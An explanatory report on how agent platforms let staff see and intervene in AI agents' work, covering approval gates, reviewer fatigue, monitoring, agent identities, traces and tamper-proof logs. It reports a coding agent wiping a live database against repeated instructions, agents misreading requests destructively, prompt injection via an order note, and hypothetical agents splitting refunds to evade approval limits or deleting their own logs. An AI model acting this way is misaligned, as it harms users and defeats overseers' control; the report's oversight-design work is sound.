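# Agent platform controls for seeing what AI agents do and intervening

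## What agent platforms are and what staff need from them

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to use, an agent acts on other systems, for example by changing a customer's record, sending an email, running code or making a payment. An agent platform is the software on which organisations build agents, give them tools and credentials, run them and manage them. Companies use such platforms for customer service, IT support and programming, and AI laboratories use them internally to write code and run research. The people responsible for these agents need to be able to find out what the agents are doing and change it.

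Definitions of "agent" vary, but agent products have much the same parts. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists a model, written instructions, a memory, tools through which the model reaches other systems, and protocols that standardise how it communicates with them. For safety, agents usually also have controls and a system for logging and monitoring. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the degree to which it can decide how to pursue its goal. An agent needs access to a payment system to pay anyone, however freely it plans its work, and with that access it can lose money even when it follows a strict procedure.

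### One run of a refund agent

Suppose an online shop runs an agent to handle refund requests. The shop has instructed the agent to refund damaged goods within thirty days of delivery. The agent has three tools, which look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. A customer writes that her £60 kettle arrived cracked and she wants her money back.

The platform puts the shop's instructions, the customer's message and any stored notes about her into a single text and passes it to the model. The model returns a tool call, which is a written request to run a tool, in this case the order lookup with her order number. The model cannot run the lookup itself, so other software does, using credentials that the shop has given the agent. The lookup shows that the kettle cost £60 and arrived nine days ago. The platform adds this result to the text and passes it all back to the model, which may then call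 the refund tool, ask for a photograph or hand the case to a person. If it calls the refund tool, the payment service moves the money and returns a confirmation, and the model chooses the next step. The loop continues until the model produces a closing message or something ends the run.

| Point in the run | What the platform can record | How the platform can interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction arrives | The customer's message and the shop's current instructions | Filter the message or refuse to start |
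| Model decides | The model's plan or written reasoning, where available | Halt the run or pass the case to a person |
| Model calls a tool | The tool's name, the order and the amount | Block the call or hold it for approval |
| Tool runs | The time, the credentials and whatever the tool reports | Cancel, if the connected system allows it |
| Result returns | The text of the result | Withhold it from the model or end the run |
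| Run ends | The trace, meaning the ordered record of the whole run | Reverse the refund, if possible, or suspend the agent |

The tool call is the most valuable of these points because no money has moved yet and the request is already in a form that software can check, specifying the tool, the order and the £60 amount. The model's written reasoning is a weaker guide because, as IMDA warns, it may not faithfully explain what the agent does. Once the tool runs, the platform may have no record of what happens. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote in 2026 with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, notes that tools may operate outside what an agent system monitors. In the shop's case, the trace may show only that the refund tool reported success, while the payment service holds the record of where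 the money went.

The results a tool returns need checking as well as the requests sent to it. Results can contain instructions as well as data. For example, someone could plant an instruction in an order note for the agent to refund everything on the account. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend human control points throughout the work: live monitoring and interruption during a task, mandatory approval at decision steps, and auditing and reversibility afterwards.

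### The parties behind the agent

Several organisations are involved in the kettle refund. The model developer trained the model, and the platform provider supplies the agent platform. The shop is the deploying organisation, which puts the agent into use and is accountable for what it does. IMDA's account of the supply chain also includes firms that provide tools and developers who build finished agents for others to deploy.

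In the shop, the responsible staff are the people whose job is to operate, secure or answer for the agent, perhaps an operations manager and a security engineer. The customer is the end user. In other cases, the end user may be an employee, such as a programmer who gives tasks to a coding agent. One organisation can fill several roles. For example, an AI laboratory that runs its own model on its own platform to write its own code is the model developer, the platform provider and the deploying organisation.

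The roles matter because each party knows different things. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) observe in *Regulating AI Agents*, a study of the European Union's AI Act, that model developers generally have more technical expertise, while organisations further down the chain better understand how people will use the system. A model developer cannot fully foresee risks that arise only once the model is working with a particular set of tools. The shop knows its refund policy and its customers, but it may know little about the model. People disagree about which party should hold which control. IMDA advises organisations that buy agents from outside vendors to ask for features such as logs of tool calls and a separate identity for each agent, and to consider narrowing what the agent does if the vendor cannot supply them.

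### Why run-time choice changes supervision

A conventional refund program follows a written rule, such as paying if the order is less than thirty days old and a clerk has marked the item as damaged. A reviewer can read that rule before release, test both branches and expect the same input to give the same output next month. An agent's actions cannot all be listed and tested this way. According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, even identical prompts can lead to different actions, because the model's output involves chance and because the text it reads and the conditions around it change. Agents may also start secondary tasks or create other agents that operators do not see. Testing before release can show how a refund agent tends to behave but not what it will do with each new complaint, so some supervision has to happen while the agent works.

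Two trials from 2025, described by Gardhouse and colleagues, illustrate the difficulty. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending business. Claude found suppliers and adjusted stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, with improved models and a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Models have improved since, so the size of the losses is poor evidence about current agents. The contrast between the two offices is more informative, because good results in one did not carry over to the other, where the people were different.

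Even so, the difference between agents and ordinary software is one of degree. According to IMDA, most agent systems in companies combine fixed rules with some autonomy. The shop could write the thirty-day rule into the refund tool itself, and that part of the system would then behave like any other program. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to manage agents within their existing cyber security frameworks. Code review, access control and incident response still apply, but they don't cover the decisions that the model makes after release, which are the decisions staff most need to see.

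### Visibility, intervention and effective oversight

Visibility is the ability of responsible staff to find out which agents exist, what they are doing and what they have done. Intervention is any action staff take to change, pause, restrict, stop or reverse what an agent does. Even when a platform offers plenty of both, its staff may be unable to prevent harm, so it helps to ask what a person needs to oversee a system well.

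In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the purpose of oversight. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions are met. Causal power means the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access means the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what might go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. Self-control means the person can choose a course of action and follow it through, which someone exhausted or numbed by dull work may be unable to do. Fitting intentions mean the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to other interests.

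Intervention controls give staff causal power, and visibility gives them part of the epistemic access they need. Even a perfect trace is of little use to someone who does not know the refund policy or cannot tell what the pause button will do to refunds already under way.

The refund agent shows why staff need both visibility and the ability to intervene. Suppose customers discover a wording that gets the agent to refund goods that arrived intact. A manager who can see everything the agent does but can't intervene reads the traces as they come in and spots the pattern. She then watches each £60 refund go out while she waits for the platform provider to answer her email. Sterz and colleagues call someone in this position a mere observer.

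If she instead has a stop button but no traces, her screen shows the number of requests closed and the average time to close them. Both figures look excellent because an agent that grants every request works quickly, so she has no reason to press the button. If a colleague in accounts raises the alarm and she presses it, she cuts off honest customers too, and she cannot tell which of last week's refunds to recover. With both the button and the traces, she could find the runs that contain the phrase, suspend the refund tool while leaving order lookups in service, and give accounts a list of the payments to check.

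Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only appear to work, such as a stop button that does nothing or a situation in which nobody acts on what the overseer does. A button that halts the agent but lets a queue of approved refunds run at the payment service is close to a pseudo-option, because it doesn't stop the refunds, which are what the manager cares about.

Sterz and colleagues adopt the view that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, although they warn against reading this as a legal test. If the shop names its manager as the person responsible for the agent but gives her neither traces nor a working means of stopping it, she does not meet the conditions for moral responsibility.

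Self-control and fitting intentions depend more on the job than on the platform. A support manager whose bonus rises with the number of complaints closed, for example, has a reason to let doubtful refunds through. Design can still help. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on workshops and on research into how jobs affect the people who do them. It extends the four conditions into advice for interface designers and suggests that motivating work makes fitting intentions more likely.

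The four conditions are best used to find what is missing from an oversight arrangement, since meeting them does not show that the arrangement is adequate. They come from conceptual analysis, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much knowledge or power is enough in a given setting. Their examples include a factory robot and a tool that assesses university applications, where the overseer's task is easier to picture than it is with an agent working across several systems.

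### Residual risk and four views of control

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its controls. For the shop, it includes the wrongful refunds that still get through, and someone authorised to do so must judge whether that loss is acceptable.

People who agree on all this still disagree about which control to rely on most. Some favour approval, where a person decides before the agent takes any consequential action. A manager might, for example, confirm every refund above £50. Others prefer supervision, where the agent works while staff keep a full record, watch it live and step in when something looks wrong. A third group doubts that people can keep up and relies on automated monitoring, in which software, often a second AI model, reads the agent's activity and alerts staff or blocks an action. A fourth group relies on enforced limits, which are rules the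 platform applies whatever the agent decides. The refund tool might refuse any payment above £100, or a second refund on the same order, whatever the customer says.

Most platforms combine several kinds of control. IMDA counts access limits, automated guardrails, human approvals and logging among the usual parts of an agent, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise overlapping several layers so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them. IMDA has collected examples from companies. Dayos, an automation company, sorts its internal IT requests by how much harm an error would do, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the fix. The agent is not allowed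 to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, also monitors commands and can require fresh approval for one that looks suspicious, even if the user has already allowed commands of that kind. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and neither gives a failure rate for the controls.

A shop that combines controls still relies on some more than others. If it requires approval only for refunds above £50, the refund for the cracked kettle goes to a manager and one for a £40 toaster does not. For the toaster, the shop depends on its limits, its monitor and whoever reads the traces. A wrongful refund that they all miss is part of the residual risk.

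## The case for human approval before consequential actions

People who favour approval point out that some actions cannot be undone. A manager who reads yesterday's traces may recover a mistaken refund, but she cannot unsend an email or restore a database that nobody backed up. An approval gate makes an agent wait for a person's decision before acting, so the manager can refuse an action before it takes effect.

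@IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」*, a Japanese survey of agent accidents, recounts a case where an approval gate could have helped. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, was building a product with an agent from the coding company Replit. He told the agent eleven times, in plain language, to change nothing. It wiped the live database anyway, destroying more than 1,200 records, because it judged that recreating the tables was the cleanest fix. Lemkin's instructions were only text for the model to weigh. An approval gate is part of the software that runs the tool, so it would have held the command until Lemkin approved it, whatever the model concluded. IMDA's guidance on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, advises organisations to enforce approval through system controls where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt.

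A person may also know what an ambiguous request meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of mistakes by Claude Code, its coding agent. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have been a colleague's. A general rule for either case is hard to write, but the user could have explained the request in seconds.

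Approval also identifies who allowed each consequential action. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises organisations to log every decision with the time and the reviewer's identity. Elsewhere, AWS also recommends logging the reviewer's reasons. If a £900 refund turns out to be fraudulent, the shop can ask the manager why she approved it. To judge her fairly, the shop also needs a record of what she saw. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a paper on approvals in agent workflows, notes that when approval happens in a separate system, the agent software's own log may keep the outcome without the evidence. A manager whose screen showed £90 could then be blamed for approving £900.

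### When an agent should have to ask

IMDA's framework, in the version it updated in June 2026, lists four triggers for approval:

- **High stakes:** the agent is about to edit sensitive data, make a final decision in a field such as healthcare or law, or do something that may create legal liability.
- **Irreversibility:** it is about to delete data permanently, send a communication or make a payment.
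- **Atypical behaviour:** it opens a database outside its work, for example, or picks a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- **User-set thresholds:** the user has asked to approve certain actions, such as purchases above a chosen amount.

The shop can judge the stakes and reversibility of each tool's actions in advance, for example by separating the refund tool, which moves money, from the order lookup. Atypical behaviour is harder to catch because it has to be detected while the agent is running. A gate that examines each call separately treats the fortieth £60 refund to the same address like an ordinary single refund. Thresholds have a similar gap, since two £40 refunds to one customer both pass under a £50 limit.

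People also disagree about which actions are reversible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) would let an agent send an email without approval as long as it notifies the user, who can undo it. IMDA treats sending a communication as irreversible. Whether an email can be undone depends on the mail system, because staff can stop a message that waits a minute in an outbox but not one that has reached the customer. Smashing Magazine's *Designing For Agentic AI* (2026) calls for user confirmation of financial transactions of any amount, which would rule out a spending threshold for approval.

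Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions would seldom interrupt most agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where version control makes many changes easy to undo, so an agent that issues refunds all day would have a much higher share of irreversible calls.

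### How a gate works

Suppose the shop requires approval for refunds above £50 and the agent tries to refund the £60 kettle. The platform holds the tool call in a queue instead of running it. It also saves the run's state so that the run can continue hours later. This state includes the text the model has read, the results of earlier calls and the pending request. The platform then shows the manager the proposed refund.

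*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends showing the reviewer the action, the agent's reason for it, what will change and how to undo it. For the kettle, the screen might show the amount, the delivery date, any earlier refunds to this customer and a warning that the shop may be unable to recover the money. IMDA wants approval requests to be short and to state the risk, because few people can decipher a long log. Commercial products often request approval for very small steps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared 15 agent systems and found that most ask about one command or call at a time. The reviewer then has to work out what each step is for.

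The manager approves or rejects the request. Some software, such as LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets her edit it, so she could reduce the refund before it goes out. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring a written justification. The platform records her decision and resumes the run. If she approved, the tool runs and the model receives the result. If she refused, the platform cancels the call and tells the model, which might then write to the customer or pass the case to a colleague.

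A platform needs a rule for approval requests that nobody answers. AWS warns that approval flows without timeouts leave agents stalled indefinitely while reviewers are away. *ClawGuard* (2026), a security framework for agents, sets a time limit, after which it blocks the call and logs the event, as it would after a refusal. IMDA recommends denial by default when supervisors are unreachable, and also when an agent attempts a new kind of action for which no approval policy exists. Denial is the safe choice for a payment, but an agent that stops halfway through moving records between two systems may leave both incomplete. AWS therefore also advises having someone to escalate to when the usual reviewer is unavailable.

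An approval should cover one exact action. If the agent could change the amount or the payee after the manager agreed, it could make a payment she hadn't approved. The platform can prevent this by storing the request she approved, comparing it with the call about to run, and asking again if they differ. It should also check that the facts still hold, since a clerk may have refunded the same kettle while the request was in the queue.

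*Guarded Commits* considers an agent that asks to merge its own code into a protected copy of a project. Only the component that validates the change must hold the merge credential, because an agent that held it could merge without validation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, describes a related weakness. A request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. If the approval covers only the script's name, the agent can also rewrite the script afterwards.

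### Dayos and Tencent

The automation company Dayos divides its IT requests into three tiers by risk. In the lowest tier, the agent proposes a fix, and the employee who asked for help, rather than an engineer, confirms it or pushes back until the ticket closes. Each action leaves a record of how the agent classified the request and how confident it was, for the reviewer to check in the fortnightly audit.

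The middle tier, where an engineer must approve each fix, covers work such as updating the chart of accounts or diagnosing a failed connection between systems. The agent checks logs, queries the connected systems and writes up the probable cause with a proposed fix. This is a good use of human approval, because the engineer receives a diagnosis along with the command. Dayos keeps the agent away from the highest tier, which includes production deployments and changes to permissions, rather than relying on approval there. It says it will reconsider once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have proved effective.

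The tier boundaries are open to question. Access requests sit in the lowest tier because staff can revoke access, but someone who wrongly has access for a week may copy files, and revoking access won't undo that. The agent also judges each ticket's urgency and complexity, so a sorting error could let a request bypass the engineer, and the fortnightly sample might miss it. Dayos reports that it retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licences, but these figures don't measure safety.

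Tencent's CodeBuddy sets its default permissions by type of action. The agent can read files without asking but needs approval to edit them, which lasts for one session. Shell commands also need approval, which is permanent for the project or the command once given. Network requests need approval too. External tools follow rules that allow their use, deny it or require approval, with an extra check when a new tool server first connects. Users and organisations can loosen these settings for, say, a documentation site and tighten them for a project that holds passwords or touches live systems.

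CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain English. In Tencent's example, the agent proposes a long database command and says that it will make a compressed backup, save it under today's date and leave the original unmodified. Users need explanations like this. In 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, an approval prompt gave the user too little information, usually because it showed a command and not its effect on files. But the reviewer then depends on the explanation. In Tencent's example, the backup is described as "a read-only operation", which is true of the original database, but the command also creates a second copy of every record, and a security engineer would want to know who can open the backup folder.

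Permanent approval of shell commands is the riskiest default because a shell command can do far more damage than an edit to one file. CodeBuddy reduces that risk by monitoring commands. For example, if a developer has allowed the agent to fetch a documentation page, and a later command starts with the same fetch but then writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can prompt for approval again. If the monitor detects nothing wrong, the old approval still lets the command through.

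### Whether reviewers read what they approve

An approval gate gives little protection if the reviewer clicks without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier post. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that a careful reviewer would also approve, so neither figure proves carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that they look harder at plans. They may, but developers can also reject a plan because they prefer another design, and such rejections are weak evidence of how well they spot danger.

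Anthropic's experiment is better evidence because the researchers knew which request was dangerous. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing harmful ran if they did. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

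The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no customers or code of their own to lose, so they may have taken less care than an engineer working in her company's database. The decline over a session may also partly reflect who reaches the fiftieth prompt, since people who click quickly see more prompts. Anthropic published the result while announcing that an automated classifier would replace most prompts by default, and the figures helped justify that change. Still, even if real reviewers caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would miss more than half of them. Willison (2026), an independent developer commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but wants outside confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

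Repetition is one likely cause of inattentive approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, cites earlier research showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings and that displaying a request does not ensure they understand it. Another is automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system, which IMDA says is especially likely when the system has been reliable. An engineer who has approved two hundred sound fixes reasonably expects the next one to be sound, so a better agent can make its reviewer less watchful. In Kopalnia Wiedzy's Polish report *Jak ludzie kontrolują AI?*, the AI ethics researchers Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi add that a reviewer must reconstruct work she did not do. This can be harder than doing part of it herself, and an overloaded reviewer starts to take fluent writing as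 a sign that the work is correct.

Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. In 80 of the 290 reports of file damage, the user had let the agent act without prompts. These reports cannot show how often automatic approval leads to file damage, because people do not report sessions that went well.

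Anthropic interprets reduced manual approval more favorably in its study of agent autonomy, concluding that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. Among people who joined Claude Code after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic argues that a legal requirement to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

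The figures are consistent with that conclusion but do not establish it. People who persist for 750 sessions may always have differed from those who gave up, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Most of the interruptions may not have prevented any harm. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 by cause and found that people interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). An interruption also comes after the agent has started work, which may be too late if it has already sent an email.

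### Fewer gates and better checks on reviewers

Defenders of approval reply that this evidence counts only against requiring approval for every action. AWS agrees that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamping, and advises pausing an agent only where human judgement changes the outcome. Anthropic has replaced most of its approval prompts but still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

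Human approval is more practical when only selected actions require it. HackerNoon's *The Oversight Fatigue Problem* uses the example of 50 agents that each make 20 tool calls an hour. If a company sends a tenth of those calls to reviewers, they receive 100 requests an hour, which at two minutes each is full-time work for more than three people. If it sends only 0.8%, the share classed as irreversible in Anthropic's study, one person can review the resulting eight requests an hour.

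Fewer requests may not be enough, however. Early in their sessions, before much fatigue could build up, Anthropic's testers still approved more than four in five of the dangerous commands. The experiment did not test qualified reviewers who see eight well-explained requests an hour, so it does not show how well selective gates would work. IMDA wants reviewers to have the expertise to judge what the agent proposes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi would require them to state their reasons before approving anything important. Both measures slow reviewers down, so they are practical only when requests are rare.

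An organisation also needs to be careful about which approval gates it removes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests tracking approvals and considering automatic approval for any type of action that users always accept. If users accept almost everything by reflex, this approach removes gates without anyone having judged the actions safe.

IMDA recommends checking that reviewers stay alert by auditing the override rate, which is how often they reject or modify what the agent proposes. It warns that a low rate may signal rubber-stamping. Smashing Magazine focuses on high rates and advises reviewing the model when users take over more than 10% of its plans. A 3% rate could therefore be a concern under IMDA's guidance but acceptable under Smashing Magazine's. The override rate alone cannot show whether reviewers are attentive, because it also depends on how often the agent makes mistakes.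 Suppose 20 of 1,000 refund requests are wrongful. A careful manager who refuses exactly those 20 and a careless one who refuses 20 at random both have an override rate of 2%, but the careless manager catches, on average, fewer than one of the wrongful refunds.

IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues' and tracking response times, since very quick decisions may indicate fatigue or over-trust. An engineer who approves a 300-line database change in four seconds has not read it. A slow approval doesn't show that she read it either, because she may have been away from her desk. Two seconds may be enough to review a password reset, so response times are most useful when the organisation compares requests of the same kind.

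Acceptance rates are no better as a measure of quality. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou's study of 25,264 code changes that agents proposed on GitHub between May and July 2025. A single developer handled 78.9% of them. Projects accepted 81.2% of the changes that one person reviewed and 80.3% of those that several people handled. These similar rates do not show whether a second reviewer helps, because single reviewers mostly handled new features while groups mostly handled repairs, and the data do not cover how many accepted changes the projects later had to reverse or fix.

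The shop can measure its reviewers more directly by copying the design of Anthropic's experiment. It could plant refund requests it knows are wrongful, block payment on any that are approved, and count how many the manager refuses. This tests only whether reviewers catch the kinds of faults someone thought to plant, so a manager who refuses every refund with a false order number may still approve one with a convincing photograph of a broken kettle. Smashing Magazine proposes a simpler check for designers, in which test participants try to list the steps of a plan ten seconds after it disappears from the screen.

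## The case for a full record and live supervision

Supervising agents as they work takes far less human time than approving each step. In HackerNoon's example, 50 agents make 1,000 tool calls an hour, and approving them all would take more than 33 hours of staff time. If one call in 200 raises an alert, a supervisor has five to investigate and can spend the rest of the hour reading a sample of ordinary runs.

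Stopping an agent for approval every few minutes would also remove much of the reason for giving it long runs. According to BestHub's *AI Agents*, which summarises Anthropic's data on Claude Code, the longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

Supervision also covers actions that no gate stops, such as the £40 toaster refund, which is below the shop's approval threshold. If the shop keeps a full record, staff who discover a fraud a month later can search the record for every similar refund.

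### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to learn who uses AI agents and where, why and how they use them.

An agent identifier shows the other parties to an interaction that an agent is involved, and it may show which one. For instance, the refund agent's request to the payment service could carry a header with the agent's number. The number can lead to an "agent card" describing the agent's underlying model, the tools it can use, and the people and companies behind it. If someone reports a scam, an investigator can follow the identifier on the payment to the card and ask the deploying organisation to shut the agent down.

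Real-time monitoring checks activity as it happens. Chan and colleagues think it is best suited to clear rules, such as spending caps, limits on tools and bans on sharing sensitive data, because the software must respond immediately. It can also compare agents, which is useful because one agent moving money quickly may be harmless, while thousands doing so at once could overload a system. Monitoring does not require storing the data it checks, which matters to customers who do not want a provider to keep their data.

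Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs. The deploying organisation's log can show how a tool's response changed the agent's next step, and the tool provider's log can show what the tool did. Some harms take a long time to appear. For example, bias in an agent that screens job applicants may become visible only across many hires, so the logs may need to outlast the agent.

Chan and colleagues offer these measures as options and call for research into whether they are feasible. Platforms have since built versions of all three, and official guidance has adopted similar ideas. A companion report on agent risks in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes traceable identity and auditability among its design principles, and interruptibility and legibility among its operating principles.

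### Registers and separate identities

Staff need to know which agents exist before they can supervise them. An agent register lists each agent with the person who answers for it. Microsoft sells one as part of Agent 365, its product for managing an organisation's agents. Agent 365 became generally available to commercial customers on 1 May 2026, according to Microsoft's documentation. Each entry can include the agent's publisher, platform, owner, permissions, tools and usage, according to *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026). A map shows which agents connect to each other. The detail varies with where and how the agent was built, so an entry for an outside product may have only a few of these fields.

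An owner's name is useful only while it is current. Agent 365 prompts administrators to assign owners to unclaimed agents, and a standard rule can reassign agents whose owners have left, starting with those built in one of Microsoft's tools. Automatic reassignment puts a current name on record, but the new owner may know nothing about the agent.

Each agent also needs its own identity. If the refund agent, a stock agent and a clerk all log in to the payment service with the same account, the service's records show a single user. Nobody can tell which of them issued a refund, and closing the account stops all three. Microsoft (2025) announced that every agent in Agent 365 would have an identity in Entra, the company's system for managing logins and permissions. Microsoft's *Agent 365 observability concepts* explains that when an agent sends its activity records, the server compares the agent's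 number in those records with the identity used to log in and rejects a mismatch. This check keeps one agent's activity out of another's record, but it cannot confirm that the activity took place as reported.

Many agents use the access rights of the person they work for, so their records have to name both the agent and that person. Pozin and Baroudi describe a riskier arrangement in which an agent's tools run with the credentials of whoever built it. A junior clerk using such an agent might reach files that only its builder should see, and the file system would log the builder's name. Security teams can search Agent 365 for agents set up this way, using a function that was in preview in May 2026.

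### A sample trace

*AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), which proposes a model for governing AI in companies, lists facts that organisations often cannot establish after an agent acts: who had access to the information, which policy applied, which tool the agent called and who approved the action. In one example, a customer-support agent follows an out-of-date policy, uses a tool with wider permissions than the employee it serves, and skips an approval. The model may have done exactly as instructed, but the logs may still lack the detail needed to reconstruct what happened.

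A good trace connects these facts. In the invented run below, a clerk at the shop asks the refund agent to settle a complaint about a £90 coffee grinder. The refund agent hands the payment to a sub-agent, another agent it calls to do part of the work.

| Field | Sample entry | Question staff can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Run | R-2207, started 10:42 | Which entries belong together? |
| User | M. Shah, support clerk | Who asked for the work? |
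| Agent | Refund agent 3, version 14 | Which agent took the request? |
| Sub-agent | Payments agent 1, called by refund agent 3 | Which agent acted, and which one delegated the task? |
| Tool call | Issue refund, order 5518, £90, 10:43 | What did the agent try to do? |
| Permission | Allowed up to £100 under refund policy 6 | Which rule let the agent try? |
| Approval | T. Reed, 10:47; screen showed the amount, order and delivery date | Who agreed, and on what information? |
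| Result | Accepted, payment reference P-8841 | What happened, and where can staff confirm it? |

Suppose accounts finds a week later that the customer received two refunds for the grinder. An investigator uses the payment reference on the bank statement to find this run. The user field names Shah, who can explain that the customer had complained twice. The permission was valid and the amount was correct, but the approval entry shows that Reed approved the refund from a screen that left out the earlier one. The shop has no reason to blame Reed, and it can fix the screen and search for other refunds approved the same way. Without the approval field, the investigator would know that the shop had paid twice but could easily blame the wrong person or agent.

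Real platforms record some of these fields more reliably than others. Microsoft lists the fields an agent must supply to pass validation for its store. For a tool call, they include the user, the agent, the tool, the arguments (here, the order number and the amount) and the result. The entry for the start of a run has an optional field for the agent that delegated the task. Neither list, required or optional, includes the permission that applied or a person's approval. A developer could therefore meet Microsoft's requirements and still leave the investigator to look for Reed's decision in another system.

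Sure's minimum record for retrieving company information shows what a fuller permission entry might contain. It includes the query, the identity of the user or agent, the source and its version, the access decision, and the reason for allowing, refusing or redacting the result. With the version number, staff can tell whether the agent read last year's refund policy.

A common format makes it easier to combine records from agents built with different toolkits. Microsoft's trace format follows OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. The standard represents a run as a tree of linked entries. Microsoft has also described additions to the standard for planning steps, messages between agents, and the arguments and results of tool calls.

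### Stated reasoning and recorded actions

Some traces also include the model's written reasoning. This is weaker evidence than a recorded action because nothing outside the model confirms that the reasoning describes why the agent acted. The shop can check the payment reference in the refund entry with the payment service. If the model writes that it inspected a photograph of the cracked grinder, staff can check whether the trace contains a call to open one. They have no similar way to check a statement that it issued the refund because the customer seemed honest.

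An agent's reasoning can also be too long to read. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes Shavit and colleagues' warning that agents may produce thousands of words for each action. Microsoft's field lists require a tool call's arguments and result but make the model's "thought process" optional.

Staff should still read the model's reasoning when they have it, but give more weight to suspicious statements than to reassuring ones. If the model writes that it will split a £90 refund in two to stay below the approval threshold, that alone justifies holding the next call. But staff shouldn't clear a refund that looks wrong just because the model's explanation sounds sensible.

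A record of an agent's actions can also be wrong, depending on what produced it. Under one of Microsoft's methods, the developer adds code to the agent's application that reports each tool call and its result, so a mistake in that code can produce a false record. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a separate layer that sits between agents and tools, checks their interactions against the application's rules, and writes the audit record, so the record does not depend on an agent reporting its own activity correctly. The paper's prototype demonstrates parts of this design.

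### Live views, alerts and storage

In May 2026, the overview screen in Agent 365 showed the number of registered agents, active users, growth, total running time and risk signals. Most of these figures describe how widely an organisation uses agents, so they would not have helped the shop's manager notice the wording that got refunds for undamaged goods. The risk signals are more useful for supervision. They draw on Microsoft's security products, and an administrator who sees one can block the agent or restrict access to it. Security analysts can also open individual runs in Microsoft Defender, the company's threat-detection product, and examine each tool call.

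For the refund agent, a useful live view would compare today's refund total with that of a normal day, list repeated refunds to the same address, and link each alert to its trace. It should also put the control for suspending the refund tool beside each alert, so that the manager does not have to look for it while the agent keeps issuing refunds.

The records also need protection from tampering. An agent with broad file permissions could delete its own log, and a manager who approved a bad refund has a motive to edit the record of her approval. An organisation can reduce both risks by sending records to a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't let agents or managers change or delete old ones. That system can also store a short code with each entry, calculated from the entry and the previous code. Altering an old entry would change every later code, so anyone who kept a copy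 of the latest code elsewhere could detect the alteration. These measures protect entries only after they are written, so they don't prevent false ones.

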